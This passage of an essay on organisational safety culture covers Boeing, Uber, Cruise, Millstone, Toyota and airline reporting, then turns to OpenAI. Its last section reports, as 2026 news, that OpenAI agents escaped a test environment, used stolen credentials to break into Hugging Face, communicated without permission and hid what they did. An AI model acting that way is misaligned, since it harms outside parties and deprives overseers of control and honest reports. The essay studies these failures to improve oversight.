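After the crashes, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA chose a panel of experts, which began work in March 2023. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour with Boeing and FAA employees, including line workers, senior executives and a Boeing director.

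The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Managers described a "safety journey" with new policies, training and committees, but many employees could not say what the programs were for, and some doubted that they would last. Boeing had asked its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

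The panel did not quantify this gap. Part of it may also reflect vocabulary, since a mechanic can report faults reliably without knowing the term "Just Culture". Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made people more guarded, so the panel may have heard too few complaints.

In 2019 Boeing had launched Speak Up, an online system for reporting concerns confidentially. The panel found several reasons why staff avoided it:

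- They doubted that it was really anonymous.
- They were unsure which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use.
- Boeing did not consistently tell people what had happened to their reports.
- A manager could end up investigating a report from within their own reporting chain.

Most people preferred to raise concerns with their manager. That can work well, since a manager may be able to fix a problem the same day. But the panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or that anyone tracked them to a solution. If a manager doesn't record a concern and then forgets or ignores it, others have no record of it to find.

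Boeing had moved certification staff into a separate organization, which made it harder to punish them. The panel considered this an improvement but thought Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that determines whom it lays off temporarily. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. According to Lauren Rosenblatt's summary of the findings in the Seattle Times article *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, employees feared retaliation and lacked confidence that their suggestions would change anything.

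On January 5, 2024, shortly before the panel finished its review, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, 2024). The panel's job was not to investigate accidents, but it wrote that serious quality problems during its review had made it more concerned that Boeing's safety messages were not reaching the whole workforce. That September, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

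### How to read a rise in reports

Suppose a company in this position receives twice as many reports through a system like Speak Up as it did the year before. Managers may call the increase a sign of trust, while critics may call it a sign of danger. The number of reports alone can't show who is right, since better-led units also reported more errors in Edmondson's hospital study. These invented figures show four ways reports could double from 100 to 200.

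| | Problems | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: more danger | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more trust | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year: more of both | 1,600 | 12.5% | 200 |
| Second year: more trust, less danger | 800 | 25% | 200 |

An accident such as the loss of the door plug could increase reports for several reasons. Inspectors might look harder and find old problems, employees might report things they once ignored, and managers might become more willing to listen.

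An independent inspection can help separate these explanations. Suppose inspectors check a random sample of aircraft in the second year and find 50 defects, 10 of which employees had already reported. That suggests employees report about 20% of defects. If all 200 reports were about separate, real defects, the factory had about 1,000 defects, and the rise in reports came from trust. If employees had reported only 5 of the 50, the estimates would be 10% and about 2,000 defects, and the rise would have come from danger. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is less accurate if inspectors and employees tend to notice the same obvious defects, because the share reported then looks too high and the total too low.

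Other data could support the estimate. An increase in people giving their names suggests trust, especially if they also say in surveys that they hold back fewer concerns. An increase in defects found after delivery, or in employees going straight to the FAA, is a worse sign. The company should also compare reports with hours worked, since a factory that hires more people will probably get more reports even if nothing else changes.

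The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the independence of certification staff were working, and Boeing did not provide any. A count of Speak Up reports could also mislead, because it rises when employees use Speak Up for concerns they would previously have taken to their managers. To rule that out, Boeing would also have to record the concerns that employees raise with their managers.

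## Self-driving cars at Uber and Cruise

Self-driving car companies resemble frontier AI developers more closely than Boeing or NASA does. Their products depend on machine learning, they need large investors, and for years they have been trying to catch up with a visible leader, Google's sister company Waymo. They also test unfinished software on public streets. At Uber, a manager warned executives about the tests five days before a car killed someone. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that a car had dragged an injured woman along the road, but they did not tell several regulators.

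### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental software, was driving itself. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before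 braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had removed or never built several safeguards that might have helped.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Uber went from two operators per car to one in the fall of 2017 | Uber went back to two |
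| Volvo's automatic braking | It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving | Uber kept it on |
| Safety management | Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager | The unit set up a separate safety department under an experienced head |

Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the two systems conflicted. But Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash. In simulations by Volvo, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

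A second operator might have helped too. The operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone. If a second person had been just as inattentive, at random times, both would have been looking away at the same time only about 12% of the time. That estimate is rough because the second operator's main task was to take notes on a laptop. But few people would watch a television show at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

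By removing the second operator, Uber probably also lost a source of reports about rule-breaking. It encouraged operators to report their colleagues, and it seldom checked the video from inside its cars unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones. Nobody reported the operator in Tempe, who had no colleague in the car to see her once she was working alone.

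Some people at Uber also knew about the software's limits. Operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but the software made no allowance for jaywalking. The engineers may have known this and relied on the operator to respond to jaywalkers, which made it more important that she watch the road.

### Robbie Miller's email

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email about safety to executives and lawyers. Packt Hub lists the recipients as Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, the vice president of software; and five others. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information made the email public in December 2018, after verifying it with current and former employees.

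Miller criticized both the software and the people supervising it. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Highways Magazine's *Uber exec “warned of safety dangers before fatal crash”* (2018), citing The Information, reports his complaint that backup drivers lacked proper training or kept their jobs "even if they repeatedly screwed up". One car had driven along a sidewalk for several meters, and Miller complained that such incidents were not reviewed for days or weeks, according to Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident*. He proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018)).

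Miller's figure for February, damage every other day, would mean about 14 cases that month, which is much higher than the official count. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, and in most of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Both figures may be right, because the NTSB counted only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller may have included human driving and minor scrapes. But an executive who saw only counts like the NTSB's would have had little reason to worry.

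What the recipients did with the email is less clear. Someone could have been looking into Miller's complaints when the crash happened, despite the title of The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. But the car in Tempe still had only one operator five days after the email. That was little time to retrain drivers or rewrite software, but Uber could have stopped sending operators out alone, since it halted all its testing on public roads the day after the crash.

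Miller left Uber the same month, though it is not clear whether the email contributed to his departure. Whatever personal consequences he expected, he sent the email to people who could have stopped the tests. The problem was *p* in the formula, the chance that a warning would change anything in time.

### Was Uber racing?

Uber said that using one operator per car allowed it to increase the number of test cars. The same staff can cover twice as many hours of driving alone as in pairs, which would have appealed to a company trying to catch Waymo, but the link to Waymo is an inference. Uber also said that a new tablet had made the second operator's work simple enough for one person, and it might have made the same change to save money even without rivals. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, including Cruise, used two operators, so competition did not force every company to use one.

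In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave a different explanation, that Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, though Miller's email shows that not everyone at Uber thought things were going well.

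The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise, a San Francisco company about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), was already charging for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

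California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing with another state regulator. The firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, GM. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. The report is therefore a good source on who knew what inside Cruise, but a weaker one on whether Cruise misled anyone.

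News of the dragging reached Cruise's senior leaders within hours, unlike bad news in the software projects that showed the mum effect. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted about the dragging in a 77-person Slack channel. During a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people, an engineer who had joined late asked him privately whether anyone had raised the issue. "Not yet. I will raise," Wood replied. By 6:45 a.m. senior leaders were discussing it.

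### What officials heard

Later that day, Cruise's staff briefed five sets of officials. They planned to show a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer questions.

| Officials, October 3 | The video | Whether staff mentioned the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 a.m. | Played twice, with connection problems | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 10:30 a.m. | Kept cutting out; Cruise sent a full copy at 1:40 p.m. | No |
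| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Most Cruise staff recalled showing all of it, with glitches; the DMV said it ended at the first stop | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | A Cruise employee recalled offering it; the commission's analyst denied this | No |
| City transit, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Played without problems | Yes, after officials asked |

Cruise's staff knew that the dragging was important. According to notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. They didn't give the answer because nobody asked.

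This approach made disclosure depend on luck, when Cruise could have told officials about the dragging in one sentence. Suppose the video has a 60% chance of playing properly, and an official who sees it has a 70% chance of noticing the dragging and asking about it. Officials would then learn about it 42% of the time.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about it drafted the first. Two people, including the deputy general counsel, had to approve his draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. A week later, Cruise stated in a second report that there was nothing new. It included the dragging only in its third report, a month after the crash, at GM's urging.

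Cruise misled journalists more deliberately. Its communications staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They kept saying so through the afternoon of October 3, hours after senior members of the team had learned that this was false. One employee wrote that senior leaders were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

### "Us versus them"

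Quinn Emanuel attributed these failings to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, a misunderstanding of Cruise's duties to the public, and an "us versus them" mentality with regulators. Staff messages show this mentality. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege", and another worried that it would "get walloped by media and enemies". When NHTSA decided to open an investigation, Cruise's staff prepared to tell the agency that the decision made them question its motives.

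Cruise had a real grievance, because early news stories blamed it for the first collision and left out the hit-and-run driver. But the company focused so much on correcting that story that it neglected the part of the accident that was its own fault. It behaved as if it had an opponent to beat, as people do in a culture of winning, but it treated journalists and regulators as the opponents rather than its competitor Waymo.

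Cruise also had business reasons to avoid a bad impression. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the company's fleet in San Francisco. That made it an awkward day to bring up the dragging, though the idea that it made staff less forthcoming is an inference.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which supports that conclusion. But one employee told the lawyers that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Although this account is secondhand, others gave similar ones. Staff may have been willing to answer the question but relieved that nobody asked it.

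The finding looks weaker because Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors, in November 2024, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Where the information stopped

At Uber, Miller's warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they did not do so in time. He had already spoken up, so urging him to would have achieved nothing. Uber needed someone with a duty to answer him within a day or two and the authority to take cars with one operator off the road.

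At Cruise, the information reached managers but not regulators, so a hotline for employees would have added little. More than 100 people there knew, and each could easily have assumed that someone else had told the regulators. Cruise needed a named person responsible for giving every regulator the full facts. Instead it sent different people to different meetings, and only Wood attended all four video briefings. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging. Two of the four employees who met the city's officials that afternoon had never seen the full video, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning".

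Those who did know and said nothing to the DMV put safety at risk, because the DMV had the power to stop the cars. Cruise's leaders also had that power. At 12:40 p.m. on October 3, after the DMV meeting had ended, engineers and safety staff asked the leaders whether to ground the fleet until the software could be fixed. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, which left the burden of proof on the people who wanted to stop. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Driverless Cruise cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks, until the DMV suspended the permit.

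Cruise had a problem similar to Uber's and made it worse by failing to inform regulators. If the DMV had understood on October 3 what the car had done, someone with no stake in Cruise's expansion could have reviewed the company's decision to keep its cars on the road.

### What became of the two programs

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Cameras now alerted operators and their supervisors when an operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee ask for testing to stop on safety grounds. Because employees could only ask, the value of the system depended on who responded and how quickly. The NTSB judged in 2019 that Uber had begun to address deficiencies in how it managed risk. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving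 company, in December 2020.

Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets in October 2023 and recalled the software in 950 cars. Eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings left. Carscoops reports that Vogt was among nine senior figures who left and that Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case, which carried a possible fine of up to $1.5 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

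## Millstone, Toyota and airline reporting: making it normal to stop the work

The failures at NASA, Boeing, Uber and Cruise show how warnings get lost, but not which remedies work. To learn that, it helps to look at places where people began to raise problems more often, or already did so every day, and at how their managers responded.

### A fuel pool in Connecticut

Millstone is a nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut. In the early 1990s its owner, Northeast Utilities, shut down the Unit 1 reactor about every 18 months to replace fuel, and moved the used fuel rods, still very hot, into a pool of cooled water. Under federal guidelines, a plant of that age should normally have moved only a third of the rods. Millstone routinely moved all of them, sometimes 65 hours after shutdown instead of the required 250. In March 1996, Time magazine reported that these shortcuts cut about two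 weeks from each refueling. Northeast paid $500,000 a day for replacement power during shutdowns, so the shortcuts saved it about $7 million each time.

George Galatis, a senior engineer, noticed the practice in March 1992 while ordering a part for the cooling system. The safety analysis covered 8 million BTUs of heat in the pool, but the plant was putting in 23 million. Galatis thought the pool might boil if the main cooling system failed. A colleague agreed but warned him that he would be "dogmeat" if he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors.

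Galatis wrote a memo that June. Over the next two years, two consulting firms and a retired NRC official reviewed his claim for Northeast, and all of them eventually supported him. The retired official suggested rewarding him. By Time's account, the company instead lowered his performance rating, sent his personnel file to its lawyers and offered to move him out of the nuclear group. He went to the NRC in April 1994 and learned that officials there had known about the practice for a decade. In August 1995 he filed a formal petition. One federal official thought this might be the first time a utility employee had sought government help to close a nuclear plant he helped oversee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*.

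A vice president at Northeast called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion. The NRC considered it safe to move all the fuel if a plant's cooling system could handle the heat. But when the NRC reviewed other plants, it found that nine sites with 15 reactors also had to change their practices or the terms of their licenses.

Galatis had an advantage over Roger Boisjoly, who could not prove that the shuttle's seals would fail. The burden of proof at Millstone was formally on Northeast, which had to have an analysis showing that the cooling was adequate and didn't have one, so Galatis didn't have to prove that the pool would boil. He still spent two years arguing with his managers before he went to the NRC.

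Northeast was under pressure to cut costs because states were starting to let customers choose their electricity supplier, and nuclear power could cost twice as much as power from fossil fuels. The company planned to cut its 3,000 nuclear staff by a third over five years. Time reported that its bonus system favored employees who didn't raise costly safety issues. Northeast said it had separate bonuses for employees who raised such issues, but Galatis never got one. In a 1996 internal document, the company reported that 38% of employees did not trust their managers enough to raise concerns willingly. About two dozen employees said in those years that Northeast had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns.

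### An order to repair the workplace

By the end of March 1996 all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down, and in June the NRC ruled that none could restart without its commissioners' approval. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996) says that the company's own reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish rather than reward people who raised safety concerns. The order, issued that October, required Northeast to write and carry out a plan for handling employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them, and to hire an outside overseer approved by the NRC.

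The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time. Its staff could not have been previously involved in the work they were overseeing. If an employee told Little Harbor about a concern but wouldn't take it to the company or the NRC, Little Harbor had to pass it to the NRC. Its contract also barred it from working for Northeast for 12 months after the oversight ended, so it had less reason to flatter the company to win more business.

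The company set itself four criteria for restarting. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, managers had to resolve them, the employee concerns program had to handle those they didn't, and managers had to find and repair troubled work groups. Little Harbor judged the company against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, interviewing 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It graded each attribute on a five-step scale from red to green, and the bottom two grades were unacceptable for restart. By April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable on all four criteria.

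Some of the numbers used to show this progress are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from Callan (1998), *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a report by the NRC's top staff official, and from company testimony in the NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998).

| Measure | 1997 | Spring 1998 | Reason for caution |
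|---|---|---|---|
| People willing to use the employee concerns program | 50–60% | Over 90% | Nearly everyone in the later survey had already used it |
| Work groups on the company's list of trouble spots | 33 | 9 | The company had changed its criteria for listing a group |
| Concerns raised anonymously or in confidence | 40% | 36% | In April 1998 it was 8 out of 20, or 40% again |

At the briefing, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked how the company decided what was good enough. A vice president replied that it looked mainly at trends and at how other plants were doing. The thresholds therefore showed whether Millstone was improving or was similar to other plants, and nobody had derived them from the risk of an accident.

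The record of concerns is better evidence.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Those the company had substantiated by April 1998 | 53 (55%) | 109 (55%) |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Share of the combined total that went to the company | 57% | 73% |

Employees brought the company twice as many concerns as before, and the same proportion were valid. If they had just become more willing to complain about trivial problems, that proportion would probably have fallen. There may also have been more problems to find, since the plant was undergoing heavy repairs. The concerns covered management and harassment as well as nuclear safety. But more problems alone would not explain why employees increasingly told the company rather than the regulator.

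By then, Northeast had replaced all but one of the senior officers and about 85% of the directors, and the concerns program had grown from three or four full-time staff to about 25. Little Harbor made 111 recommendations. In July 1997 it reported that the program wasn't following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer the company removed two contractors who worked on valves, then reinstated them after concluding that it had retaliated against them. Northeast set up a board to review every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal. Such a board can prevent retaliation that would usually be reported to a hotline only after it happened.

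Managers at the 1998 briefing also described a dispute over whether some pipe joints in Unit 3 would vibrate too much. Late in 1997, Millstone's internal oversight staff suspected that they would, and the plant's engineers disagreed. The oversight staff filed a report, and the company had to resolve the question before heating up the reactor. They had sensors placed to measure vibration in three directions. The results exposed an error in the supplier's calculation, and workers who opened the pipe found damage. A critic, the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum, thought that a desire to keep to the schedule had contributed to the problem. Even so, the lack of data led to a test at Millstone, whereas at Thiokol it had counted against the engineers.

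Unit 3 restarted in July 1998. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's* (Travers, 1999) recommended that the NRC's commissioners end the oversight, though it noted "some fragility" in the new programs. The commissioners agreed, partly because the company planned to keep paying for outside audits (NRC, 1999). A later NRC report, *Millstone Station Employee Concerns and Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection*, found a "generally healthy" environment. But a speaker at an NRC meeting in 2001 said that although Millstone was now very concerned about discrimination, many issues that employees raised were put off for years. If that was right, the company had done more to lower *C*, the personal cost of speaking, than to raise *p*, the chance that speaking would change anything. The plant seems to have stayed out of serious trouble.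 In 2020 NRC inspectors spent more than 8,000 hours on Millstone and related work and found eight violations, none serious enough to change its normal level of oversight (The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021).

The shutdown was probably Northeast's main incentive, because repairs and replacement power were costing it millions of dollars every day. The NRC also fined it $2.1 million, then a record (Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017)). Its share price fell from $26 to less than $8, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, whose first author served on a team advising the company's board. New managers, outside oversight and a threat of bankruptcy all arrived within about a year, so we can't tell from Millstone which mattered most.

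### What happens after someone pulls the cord

Toyota made it routine to interrupt work without a crisis. Its assembly lines have an *andon cord*, which workers pull when they notice a problem. People often say that any worker can stop the whole factory this way, but the device is more subtle. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's own description, and Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) adds details from a handbook on the company's methods:

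1. A worker anywhere on the line notices something abnormal and pulls a rope or pushes a button.
2. An alarm sounds, and a light shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving.
3. A team leader hurries over. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the end of the current job.
4. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, that segment of the line stops. Small stocks of partly built cars keep the neighboring segments going for a few minutes.

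Once a worker pulls the cord, the line will stop unless someone deals with the problem. Unlike the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, the worker doesn't have to prove that there is a defect or persuade a manager to act.

Toyota expects workers to pull the cord often because they use it for small problems, most of which they and the leader solve before the line stops. A pull therefore usually causes little disruption, and workers get plenty of practice at it. Leaders have to be free to come, so Toyota doesn't keep them busy making parts. When nobody is calling, they are supposed to investigate the causes of earlier calls (Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026)).

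Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, according to a 2007 BBC story that Lean Blog describes. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, which had bought similar equipment, pulled it twice a week. Ford's plant is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems. The BBC blamed the low number at Ford on generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

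Jeffrey Liker, who co-wrote the handbook, told Lean Blog that the Ford plant had not only copied the cord but also created team leaders to answer the calls. Then Ford's finance department said it would compare the plant's costs with those of a sister plant that had no team leaders, and might eliminate the role if it didn't prove its worth. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time but can't prove it. Team leaders have trouble justifying their cost when few workers call them, and workers are unlikely to start calling if they expect the role to be cut. Lean Blog also describes hospitals that set up a way to "stop the line" for patient safety and then sent the calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

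### Reports that go to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning everyone else.

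The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to fill that gap. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because the FAA recognized that its own power to punish pilots would discourage them from trusting and using the program (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA has no such power. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting and send alerts to organizations that can fix the hazard.

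Authorities can't use a report to discipline the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, according to GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter for private pilots. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within 10 days and they had no violations in the previous five years. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it, so *C* can be negative.

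According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million so far. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about 69% of them from airline and private pilots and only 3% from mechanics. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, so most people who file a report will never see an alert about it. But NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, so they can see that someone reads the reports. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

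NASA doesn't verify the reports (NASA's *ASRS Database Online*), and people choose whether to send them, so the totals can't show how often a hazard occurs. The system is good for discovering problems, but NASA can't order anyone to fix them and depends on the FAA, airlines and manufacturers to act on them.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure cooling water, and it was not designed to do so. Staff had seen acid deposits and rust for years, and had been changing clogged air filters far more often than normal.

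The NRC regulated Davis-Besse as well as Millstone. In 2001 it asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense, and had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

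Davis-Besse is unusual, and StoneTurn, a consulting firm, gives it a separate case study in a history of 30 years of improving safety in the US nuclear industry. But it shows how much it matters whether a reactor keeps running during a safety dispute. Delay cost Millstone's company money because its reactors stayed off until it had satisfied the NRC, while the company running Davis-Besse kept earning money from the plant as it discussed the inspection with the NRC.

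### What carries over to AI

David Robinson and others who call for nuclear-style care in AI are asking for habits that developed around well-understood machines. Galatis could compare the heat going into the pool with the amount in the safety analysis. An AI researcher who sees a model behave strangely in a test often has no such figure, and colleagues may reasonably disagree about whether the behavior is dangerous. A frontier AI developer can still write down, before a test, which results would stop a release. The researcher then only has to show that the model has crossed that limit, although the limit itself may turn out to be wrong.

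Other parts of the Millstone approach don't require a good understanding of the hazard. A company can measure how many concerns staff raise, how long they wait for an answer and whether those who raise concerns get worse reviews afterwards. It can also have a board check every dismissal for retaliation. None of this will show whether a model is safe, or help with dangers that nobody has noticed.

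The andon cord is harder to copy because a team leader can't diagnose a strange test result in 30 seconds. A checkpoint, such as the start of the next stage of training or a wider release, would be the equivalent of the end of a job. Any researcher could raise a doubt, and the work would pause at the next checkpoint unless a named person had resolved it. If a pause takes half a day and one in 50 reveals a serious problem, the company loses 25 days per serious problem found. It might accept that to avoid a disaster, but not if every pause takes a week. Pauses should therefore affect as little of the work as possible, and people need to be available to investigate quickly.

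Confidential reporting may be especially valuable in a field with few accidents, because it lets companies learn from near misses. Another airline's experience could have saved the TWA crew. But removing names protects an AI researcher less than a pilot, because only six people may have worked on a particular test, while thousands of pilots may fly the same approach. The FAA can also promise not to suspend a pilot's license, but an AI researcher has no license and is more likely to fear their employer. A similar system for AI would need legal protection against employers and a way to share information about hazards without revealing a company's technical secrets.

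The biggest difference is that a developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to run an AI model, so one that handles its employees' concerns badly can keep operating while it promises to improve. It could voluntarily hire an overseer on Little Harbor's terms, with simultaneous reports to an outside body and a ban on future work, but it could also decide not to renew the contract if a rival pulled ahead. Northeast couldn't end its oversight this way, because the NRC's order lasted until the NRC was satisfied.

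## OpenAI: launches, warnings and dismissals

In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into another company's servers, OpenAI voluntarily opened its internal records to investigators from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR published its findings in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including the one who had been METR's technical contact. Within days, the employee who had overseen the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches announced that he had quit because the company wasn't being careful enough.

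### Earlier resignations

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wrote that when he resigned he had already been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time".

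Leike had co-led a team looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never got the 20% share of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. This claim is more informative than a general complaint about culture, because OpenAI's records would show whether it is true. If the report is right, other employees could also have seen from the shortfall how much a safety team's requests counted.

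OpenAI broke up the team when Leike left. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by that August, including John Schulman, a co-founder. They may have left for various reasons, but the company lost people senior enough to object with some authority. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left later and warned that AI companies were taking a risky gamble. He worried about the race between developers, which no manager at OpenAI could have ended alone.

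### From July to October 2026

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the trouble began when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without permission that summer and tried to hide what they had done.

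| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the break-in. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies sign a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the break-in |
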